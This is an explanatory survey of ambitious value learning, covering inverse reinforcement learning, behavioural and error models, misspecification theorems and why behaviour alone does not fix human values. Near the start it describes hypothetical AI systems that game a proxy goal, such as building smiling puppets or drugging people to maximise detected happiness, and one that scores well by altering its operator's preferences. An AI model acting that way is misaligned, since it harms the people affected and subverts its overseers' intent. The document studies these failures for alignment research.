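# Ambitious value learning and the use of imprecise models of human values to restrict an AI

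## What ambitious value learning sets out to do

Ambitious value learning is a proposal from AI safety research for giving an AI system its goal. The system would infer a general model of what people care about from their behaviour and act on that model, rather than on a goal written by programmers. The proposal is called "ambitious" because the model has to give sensible evaluations even in situations nobody has met before. It also has to let the system get better results for people than they could get for themselves, so simply copying them would not be enough.

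Researchers turned to learning because goals written by hand tend to go wrong under strong optimisation. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares (2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 suggestion to train a simple recogniser to detect positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then build an intelligent system that acts to produce as much of that emotion as possible. Soares expects such a system to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic puppets that trigger the recogniser. Hibbard, who later acknowledged the flaw, had proposed a goal that amounts to a count of happy-looking things. The count includes no information about their size or moral worth, so the system will sacrifice both wherever doing so raises the count. Prohibitions are of limited help because the system is still maximising the count. If the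 programmers forbid puppets, it may drug people, and if they forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain.

A mild version of this has happened with a real algorithm. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. Nobody had thought to rule out a radio, and the search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift one that picked up and amplified signals from nearby machines.

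### The specification problem

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), Rohin Shah presents the idea as an answer to what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. A solution only has to settle in principle what the system should do, so it may require infinite computing power or endless questions to a human. For example, the rule "play the move that an exhaustive search of every possible game would choose" defines the best move in chess, even though the search is far too long for any computer to complete. Getting a real machine to produce the right behaviour is a further problem, which Shah equates with AI safety as a whole.

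He then assumes a particular kind of machine. It contains an explicit utility function, a rule *U* that gives every possible history of the world a number, higher meaning better, and it picks the way of acting π with the highest expected utility:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h)$$

Here *h* is a history of the world and *P*(*h* | π) is the probability of that history if the machine acts according to π. Shah assumes this model without arguing for it. He notes that people often justify it with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which says that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Given the model, only *U* is left to specify. Small errors in a hand-written *U* can lead to bad results. But machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space when it has suitable data,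 so perhaps it could find *U* from data about human behaviour. Soares makes the same argument using the example of recognising cats in videos, which trained systems can do even though nobody can write down a criterion for it.

Shah assumes literally unlimited data and computation. The learner may even put a person into an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. This assumption removes several practical problems that would matter a great deal in a real system. The machine never has to act on a half-learned utility function. It never meets circumstances so unlike its training data that the learned function stops being valid (distributional shift). Neither the learning nor the later planning gets stuck on a mediocre answer that is only better than similar ones. Setting these problems aside isolates the question of whether any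 amount of human behaviour is enough to determine what people value.

Shah told a commenter that he would go on to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. Stuart Armstrong's "no free lunch" argument is that standard machine learning cannot extract values from human data alone. *The Pointers Problem* lists this argument among the obstacles to value learning.

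The utility function to be learned may also not exist. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so observations from a thousand simulated lives might not describe any single utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are today, with their real memories, and varying only what happens next. He granted that their values might still develop in different ways, since someone who hears one convincing moral argument and not another could end up with different goals. As a fallback, he proposed dropping the claim that people have a utility function in their heads. Instead, we would rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and accept any utility function that makes it optimal. A third participant objected that the ranking would consist largely of hard judgement calls, and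 that "best" is as obscure as "true" was. Shah agreed that he was using "best" normatively. The fallback shows that a suitable utility function exists but doesn't help us find it.

### Utility, approval and inverse reinforcement learning

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the basic terms with an everyday example. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes and dislikes from her choices. When offered ice cream or vegetables, she chooses the vegetables.

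A utility function for Alice would score whole courses of events, such as a healthy old age after decades of dull dinners or a shorter life with more dessert. An assistant that had this function would still need to work out which of its actions lead to high-scoring futures. An approval function scores the assistant's actions directly, by how highly Alice would rate each one, usually after she has reflected. She might approve of the assistant ordering low-sugar ice cream but disapprove of it emptying her freezer without asking, even if that made her healthier.

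Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer Alice's goals from her choices. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function it would maximise. (Reward functions usually depend only on the current state; if they may depend on history, the difference from a utility function does not matter here.) Alice's dinner shows the difficulty, because she may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she would rather have that.

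### Where the idea came from

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) presented early algorithms for the inverse problem. They described the world by states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and characterised the set of all reward functions that would make it so. This set is large and always includes the function that assigns zero reward everywhere, under which every behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it heuristically, by choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

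A heuristic could be good enough for their purposes. One use they had in mind was apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from a demonstrator without needing to know the demonstrator's true reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's true reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A machine that is supposed to outperform the expert cannot rely on this result, because once it departs from the demonstrated behaviour, its inferred reward function is its only guide.

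The wish to outperform people came from a different group of writers, who were thinking about machines much more intelligent than humans. *Value learning*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, traces their proposals to about 2004–2010, the time of schemes such as Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, then argued that reinforcement learning is the wrong basis for such machines, because an agent of that type pursues its reward, and reward is not what people want from it. He defined "value learners" instead. A value learner does not know its utility function at the outset. It spreads probability over the candidates, updates on evidence, and judges a history by the weighted average

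$$\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

in place of a single *U*(*h*). Dewey's abstract attaches a condition: the designers must tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function. That condition carries most of the difficulty. Bayesian updating is well understood, but somebody has to decide whether Alice's dinner is evidence about her tastes, her health or her willpower.

Soares examined what could go wrong with the training data. Suppose the data consist of happy people, rated high, and people suffering pointlessly, rated low. The simplest pattern may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. A system that learned this pattern would value the puppets too, because the data include no puppet with a low rating. The system should therefore identify what its data don't cover and ask about it. But it could easily ask many questions about irrelevant differences, such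 as wind patterns and elevation, before asking whether the happy things need brains. So Soares considered systems that model the operator and act on the operator's intentions, an approach he calls "do what I mean", with inverse reinforcement learning as one version. If the operator's preferences determine the score, however, such a system could score well by changing the operator so that the preferences become easier to satisfy.

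The assumption underlying these papers, that a reward or utility function describes human preferences well, is still in use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that inverse reinforcement learning shares it with two methods for training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The word "ambitious" comes from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, published on the wiki Arbital, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner acquires a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals, and its plans over months and years might look nothing like the ones they would have made. A narrow learner acquires the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling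 an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is theoretically appealing but very hard. It has to learn people's preferences on exactly the matters where they are uncertain and contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and extend those preferences to population ethics and unforeseen technologies. He suspects that in many such cases there is no unified fact about what a person wants. The narrow version looks tractable, but it seems to give up the main benefit. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, but it apparently could not use that ability if it were confined to human subgoals.

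Christiano replies that some human subgoals are very general. People want to stay in effective control of their AI systems, to acquire resources, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A narrow learner could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity and leave its users to decide what the resources are for. It would need a robust concept of "meaningful control" but not a position on population ethics, and it could keep asking questions as circumstances changed. Christiano adds that narrow learning could improve deliberation itself. Many of the mistakes people make while thinking something through work against their short-term aims for that thinking, and an assistant could correct those mistakes without knowing what conclusion they should reach. One could then define an outcome or an action as valuable to the extent that the person would judge it so after long deliberation,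 which is close to an approval function. People working with capable assistants may also be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans of their own, in which case help with short-term goals may be all they need.

The work on Alice's vegetables helps to locate a weak point in the argument from general subgoals. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a learned reward function treats a means as an end. In their example, a common state has a reward of 0, an intermediate state has a reward of −1, and the goal beyond it has a large reward *M*. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and typically stays there for a long time. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state *M*/20. If the wait in the common state is long enough, an agent maximising its average learned reward will stay in the intermediate state for ever. It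 then receives a learned reward of *M*/20 each turn while its true reward is −1, the worst average possible in the example. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common method of learning rewards from human comparisons makes this mistake, even with unlimited data, when people judge single steps by what they expect to follow from them.

Acquiring resources is one of the clearest examples of a means. Christiano could answer that in the scenario he describes, a human stays in charge and can decide to spend the resources, whereas nobody in the three-state world can intervene. That seems a fair answer, but it depends almost entirely on the machine having learned "meaningful control" correctly.

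*What is narrow value learning?* (Shah, 2019) draws the line slightly differently, defining narrow value learning by the behaviour it produces: the system does what people want in some limited domain and is not expected to handle novel circumstances. Imitation therefore qualifies, even though an imitator need not represent any goals. So does learning from people's preferences between behaviours, which can exceed human performance because people can often judge behaviour they could not perform themselves. A commenter noted that imitators and approval-directed agents (systems that choose whichever action a person would rate highest) fall outside Christiano's definition, which requires the learning of subgoals. Shah replied that a good enough imitator would have to learn subgoals anyway, so the two definitions describe the same thing. He also treats narrowness as a matter of degree. A system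 that learns what food Alice likes is very narrow, and one that learns her life goals and helps her reach them is much less so. One that behaves well on every possible input would amount to ambitious value learning plus a working method for turning the resulting definition of human values into behaviour.

That leaves room for systems that use a general model of a person without needing it to be complete. Dai sketched one in his exchange with Shah. The AI would first learn only how people want to live while they work out their values, perhaps in safe surroundings, with time to talk and think and no strong optimising pressure. It would then infer their full utility function from how they lived under those conditions. Shah pointed out that this relies on an error model, an account of how people's choices depart from what they value. In this model, people may be wrong about anything except how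 they want their lives to go, but they could be wrong about that too. Someone who asks for freedom from manipulation might have done better to let the AI argue with them. Dai accepted this, and said he wanted the protection only because he did not know how to let an AI argue with him safely.

A forum exchange under Armstrong's post *How much can value learning be disentangled?* produced a different, two-stage idea. The first stage uses ambitious value learning to get a general model of what people value or approve of, and accepts that the model will be imprecise. The second uses that model to restrict what the AI may say and do to people, including its explanations and questions. The AI does not try to maximise the model's score. Armstrong doubts that anyone can usefully define manipulation without bringing in human values, but he thinks that giving an AI values that partly match ours, and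 banning specific practices, might make it very unlikely to manipulate people much.

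## Inferring a utility function from what people do

The first stage of that idea could use inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a list of observed choices: in each situation, or state, *s*, the person took some action *a*. The learner also needs a behavioural model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a person with a particular utility function. Then it needs a set of candidate utility functions, each with a starting probability. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the candidates that made the observed choices likely and lowers the others:

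$$P(U \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(U)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, U)$$

*P*(*U*) is the starting probability of the candidate *U*, and the product multiplies the probabilities of all the observed choices. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner still has to rescale the results to add up to one. The learner can't observe *U* directly and can only infer it from the choices by using the behavioural model, so a mistake in that model becomes a mistake about the person's values.

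### The noisy-rationality model

The simplest behavioural model has people always taking the best action. Under that model a single slip would rule out the person's true utility function for good, so most researchers assume noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality). People take better actions more often, but any action is possible:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

*P*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in state *s*. *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of that action to the person, including the consequences they can expect. The exponential function exp turns differences in value into ratios of probability. β measures how closely the person's choices follow their values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach perfect rationality.

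Suppose someone who can have either cake or salad takes the cake 70% of the time. Dividing the formula for cake by the formula for salad gives

$$\frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{salad})} = \exp\big(\beta\,(Q_{\text{cake}} - Q_{\text{salad}})\big)$$

With β = 1, the utility gap is ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 in favour of cake. With β = 2, the gap would be half as large, but cake would still have the higher utility.

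Now suppose that the sight of cake tempts this person, whether or not they think it worth eating, and that this temptation adds 1.5 to the utility gap inferred from their choices. The true gap is then about 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65. They would be better off with the salad, but an AI that ignores temptation would serve them cake.

More observations make this AI more confident in its mistake. Under the noisy-rationality model, ten meals, seven of them cake, favour a gap of 0.85 over a gap of −0.65 by about 14 to 1, and a hundred meals in the same proportion favour it by more than 300 billion to 1. If the behavioural model includes the temptation, the ten meals instead favour −0.65 by about 6 to 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that the reward inferred under a wrong behavioural model is still well defined but need not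 be the agent's own.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that letting the AI learn about temptation from the data as well would not fix this in general, even under very generous conditions. He imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem and thinks it is wide open.

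Christiano starts from the requirement that the AI should do better than the person. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person predicts their mistakes too, so an AI that acts on it can only imitate them. To improve on the person, the AI has to know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. The error model provides that information, so Christiano considers it "the main affair".

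We cannot choose the error model by its predictive accuracy. In the cake example, "prefers cake, feels no temptation" and "prefers salad, feels a temptation of 1.5" both predict cake 70% of the time, so observing more meals will not distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. Christiano doubts that we could write down the error model by hand, because human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes rather than from a rational agent with added noise. He thinks it would probably be at least as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect much help from asking what the brain is optimising, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success rather than what people value.

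Some researchers are more hopeful. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin hold that mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them, according to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that an AI that only watches cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards, but that it can tell such cases apart by changing the person's circumstances. For example, the AI might ask the cake-eater to order a day in advance, when there is no cake in sight. If temptation explains the earlier choices, cake's share of the choices should fall from 70% to about 34%.

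That would be good evidence that the sight of cake affects the choice, but it would not establish that we should respect the choice made in advance. Somebody could argue that people ordering a day ahead underestimate how much they will enjoy the cake. Christiano's lookup table already contains the person's answers under every such test, so interventions do not overcome his argument, though they help once we have settled what would count as an error.

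Christiano accepts that the method works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right, and gives the example of driving from one place to another. He doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match expert performance, so only the error model would still be missing.

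### What a wrong model gets wrong

Besides temptation, a behavioural model can leave out what the person knew, one of several omissions that Steinhardt and Evans discuss. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

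Even deciding what counts as an action involves assumptions. If somebody attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values. A learner that uses ready-made software to recognise actions in video will adopt whatever answer the software implies, because it never observes the mental processes behind the blow.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran the inference on an imaginary procrastinator, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. The model is told that doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit and has to infer how much she values finishing. Since a delay only makes the reward slightly smaller, a fully rational person would do the work on the first day or never. After six days, a model that assumed rationality plus noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she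 wrote it on the ninth day, the estimate returned to about its starting value, because the model now treated the whole sequence as noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give immediate burdens and benefits far more weight than slightly later ones, and never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Long plans make it harder to rule out a wrong theory of what someone values. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models them as enjoying boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A learner that models the plan could be right every day, but a small mistake about the details might bring its accuracy below 99%, making the wrong theory more accurate. This is one way a learner can confuse means with ends, a problem that Marklund and colleagues studied.

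One could object that real data are richer. Somebody studying for an exam behaves differently from somebody reading for pleasure, so a learner that had inferred the goal would predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans think this objection is reasonable, but they point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure, contrary to what researchers expected.

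Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage from wrong models in simulations, because an experimenter has no independent record of a real person's true reward function to check the answer against. They simulated people with known reward functions and a known bias, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism or loss aversion, and recorded how much probability the learner gave to the true reward function. Treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational, with only random errors, could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting probabilities. In many cases, though, a learner that had the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

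They also found that a biased person can be more informative than a rational one, if the learner has the right model of the bias. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned far ahead always merged between two other cars, so the learner could infer almost nothing about what it wanted. A short-sighted driver would go off the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed and would otherwise merge, so the learner could infer something about its preferences.

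Adding biases to the model is also risky, because a wrong model can make unbiased behavior look biased. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted a standard model of trial-and-error learning to data from an artificial agent that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, without bias. The fitted model showed the same positivity and confirmation biases that researchers commonly report in people. The agent had learned less from each new outcome as its evidence accumulated, but the fitted model assumed a constant learning rate, so the slowing looked like a bias. An AI that made this kind of mistake about the cake-eater would blame temptation when the person just likes cake, and would serve them salad against their wishes.

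The noisy-rationality model also makes an odd assumption about knowledge, since a person can follow its formula perfectly only if they estimate the value of every action perfectly (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026). People who are still finding out what they like do not fit this description. The paper considers the weaker assumption that such people have "no regret", meaning roughly that over time they do about as well on average as the best fixed strategy. Under that assumption, their behaviour does not generally reveal their full preferences, because it may give too little information about how they rank the options they avoid.

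Whether more data helps depends on what the observer gets wrong. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated a demonstrator who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. When the observer was wrong about the demonstrator's initial uncertainty, its errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds. When the observer assumed the wrong form of randomness in the demonstrator's choices, an error remained.

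### How far a small mistake can mislead

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right values. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) first identifies which mistakes in the model are harmless, assuming unlimited data. It uses two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the learned reward function to agree with the true one about which ways of acting are best, and the stronger requires it to rank all ways of acting in the same order.

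A learner that assumes noisy rationality meets the weaker standard as long as the person takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the exact frequencies. This covers many kinds of imperfect behaviour, but it excludes our cake-eater, who takes the worse option 70% of the time. Under the stronger standard, the learner can be wrong only about β, which rescales the whole reward function without changing the order, as it did with the cake. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same fact. A learner that assumes perfect rationality does not tolerate any kind of mistake.

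Neither standard can be met if the learner is wrong about what actions lead to, or about the discount rate γ, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Even a small mistake about either can make the learned reward function badly wrong, contrary to what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this using a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when they rank all ways of acting in the same order and 1 when the orders are opposite. If the assumed discount rate differs from the true one at all, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large. The same holds for mistakes about what actions lead to.

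Some algebra shows how this can happen. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. Over a whole course of events, these additions cancel for anyone whose discount rate is γ, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state. They make no difference to that person's behaviour, so a learner that assumes γ may return the reward function with or without them. If the true discount rate is γ′, the additions no longer cancel. Each later visit to a state *s* leaves behind

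$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s)$$

If the assumed rate is 0.95, the true rate is 0.94 and Φ(*s*) = 1000, every visit to *s* appears to be worth an extra 10 units. The person's behaviour doesn't limit the size of Φ, so this spurious reward can outweigh everything they care about.

Skalse and Abate also prove that slight inaccuracies in the observed behaviour can produce errors close to the maximum, for any behavioural model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward function. A person who takes cake 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who takes it 49.9% of the time, though they have opposite preferences. This result seems less alarming than the one about discounting, because the distance measure does not reflect how strong a preference is, and someone who hardly cares which dish they get is hardly worse off with the wrong one. Skalse and Abate call their measure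 quite strong and suggest that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

A result from their earlier paper may be more serious for ambitious value learning. Even when the behavioural model is exactly right, none of the standard models guarantees that the learned reward function will still identify the best actions once the consequences of actions change. An AI that is supposed to act well in situations nobody has encountered needs that guarantee.

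Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the behavioural model can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof invents a person whose biases occur at exactly the actions in the data set. They think this unlikely in practice, and prove a second theorem for better-behaved cases:

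$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward, where θ* is the set of numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ is the learner's estimate of them. On the right, *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the person's real choice probabilities π* are from the model's probabilities π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant *c* is larger when the choices determine θ more precisely. If the theorem applies, halving the error in the behavioural model halves the bound on the error in the reward.

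It applies under two assumptions. The first is a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the value of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. The second is that a single reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the second assumption. The additions with Φ violate it by producing infinitely many reward functions that fit equally well.

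The two sets of theorems are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the unknown reward is a single number, such as the position of a landing pad, which rules out an arbitrary Φ. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, if the true one is still among them. That is easy to ensure for a landing pad, but for human values in general we would need to know a good deal about those values before we could choose the candidates.

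Hong and colleagues also tested their conclusion on people. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined play, then had a learner infer the position of the pad. At first the learner's model of the player was near-optimal, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. The closer the model came to the human play, the smaller the error in the inferred position, and there was no sign that a slightly wrong model gave a terrible answer.

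*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to close the gap by bringing people's answers closer to the model. In one experiment, while people compared pieces of behaviour, the researchers gave them information computed from the true reward function to see whether their preferences would move towards those the model assumes. In both this experiment and the lander test, the researchers already knew the task's true reward function, so they could tell how far people's behaviour departed from it. Nobody can yet do this for a person's values as a whole.

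## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

If nobody can write the error model by hand, the learner might infer it together with the person's values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this fails without further assumptions. It fails even when the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, as the AI does in Christiano's easy goal inference problem.

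### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. The reward function *R* gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each state:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner includes everything that turns what people want into what they do, such as their intelligence, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible if together they produce exactly the observed behaviour. The learner has to choose one of the compatible pairs, and the AI then acts on that pair's reward function.

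Every possible reward function is compatible with the observed policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy.

For example, suppose Ben's office has a drinks machine with two buttons, and he always presses the one for tea. Leaving ties aside, he prefers either tea or coffee. A planner has to settle what he would press in each case, so only four planners are possible:

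| Planner | Ben's choice if he prefers tea | Ben's choice if he prefers coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | tea | coffee |
| Anti-rational | coffee | tea |
| Always tea | tea | tea |
| Always coffee | coffee | coffee |

Each planner can be paired with either preference, which makes eight pairs. Ben presses tea in four of them, and in two of those four he would rather have coffee, because he is either anti-rational or presses tea regardless. A learner that started with equal probability on all eight pairs would consider both preferences equally likely, however many times it saw Ben press tea. Anyone who knows Ben would say that he likes tea, but they would be assuming that people usually try to get what they want. That is a good assumption, but it did not come from watching the machine.

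An AI that orders drinks for Ben could therefore make a serious mistake. If his preferred drink is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1, the AI may lose 2 units whichever drink it orders, and tossing a coin only reduces the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the human's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. They see this result as an instance of David Hume's principle that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

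### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face data that fit many hypotheses, and they usually deal with this by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their main result is that three absurd pairs are among the simplest of all compatible pairs:

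- a rational planner, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person does in each state and 0 for doing anything else;
- an anti-rational planner, with the same reward negated;
- a fixed planner that returns the person's policy whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything.

"Rational" here means choosing the action with the highest immediate reward, and "anti-rational" means choosing the one with the lowest. If Ben burns his tongue on his tea every morning, the rational pair implies that he did exactly what he wanted. The anti-rational pair implies that he has always made the worst available choices. An AI that maximised that pair's reward function would try to get him to do anything except what he does now. Under the fixed planner with the empty reward, nothing matters to Ben, so his values place no restriction on what the AI does.

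The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is. A program that contains this pair can apply the planner to the reward function and so obtain the policy π. A few more lines turn π into the planner *p*<sub>π</sub>, which ignores its input and returns π, and attach a reward of zero. So for every compatible pair (*p*, *R*),

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity and *c* is the length of the extra lines. The rational and anti-rational pairs need a check of whether an action agrees with π, and a search for the largest or smallest reward. These are short programs too.

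The size of *c* depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the digit 0 stands for Ben's true preferences and biases, and applying Occam's razor would then identify them. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the few operations used in the proof be short to write. Ordinary programming languages should meet this requirement.

They also prove that the planner and reward function we would consider correct can both be reversed without changing the behaviour they produce. The reversed pair consists of the negated reward function and a planner that treats every reward function as the original planner treats that function's negative. The program for this pair is only slightly longer, so simplicity gives little protection against mistaking a person's values for their exact opposite.

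Even a slight difference in length could be enough to favour the correct pair, but the reversed pair is not guaranteed to be the longer one. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's starting probability, so if the reversal added ten bits, the correct pair would be about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one. However, a program that searches for the smallest value is no longer than one that searches for the largest, and a person's values might be easier to describe as penalties to minimise than as rewards to maximise.

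Other measures of simplicity do not seem to work much better. If running time counts as well as length, the fixed planner with the empty reward still scores well because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not exclude the empty reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner does not exclude the rational and anti-rational pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the fixed planner in some situations and the rational one in the rest.

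### Is the correct pair much more complex?

These results show that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the correct pair is far above it. If the correct pair were the simplest, Occam's razor would at least weakly favour it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is not close to the minimum, and they give informal arguments for this.

The main argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of information about mistakes. Experimenters have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much the person will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete record of behaviour includes what people would pay in every case, but not how much of each price is a mistake. Unlike the absurd pairs, a reasonable pair has to include this kind of information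 for every decision a person could make.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants gave different answers to a well-known puzzle about rational choice, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. So even for the same behaviour, which pair seems "reasonable" depends partly on who is judging and what they have recently heard. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple theory of human rationality.

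This is much weaker than a proof, because the correct pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behaviour, which is also very complex. If Ben's brain contains something like goals and a planning process, the shortest program that reproduces his behaviour might have to include them.

The argument may also be too strong, because a version of it applies to physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe by an empty starting state and a law that lists every event in order. By the same construction as before, this explanation is almost as simple as the simplest correct one, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. But a physicist can often manage with accurate predictions, whereas the AI also has to separate the values from the mistakes. There is also less reason to expect a clean division between values and mistakes in people than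 between laws and starting state in physics. The shortest program for a human brain may have many interacting parts, none of which is obviously "the reward function", so someone would have to decide which parts count as values.

The conjecture seems plausible, but the problem for ambitious value learning doesn't depend on it, because an AI designer would need a positive reason to trust that the simplest pair is the correct one.

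### The milder ambiguity of rational agents

Even if we assume the person is rational, some ambiguity remains, such as the arbitrary additions with Φ. It is less severe than the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because this assumption fixes the planner and leaves only the reward function unknown.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible when the learner has unlimited data and the right behavioural model. A noisily rational person's behaviour determines their reward function except for additions with Φ and changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. Suppose the person can bet on a fair coin. A reward of 10 for heads and −10 for tails has the same expected value as a reward of 0 for both, so their behaviour will never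 distinguish the two. More reward functions remain possible for a perfectly rational person, because their choices show which actions are best but not by how much. Doubling all the rewards, for example, would not change what they do.

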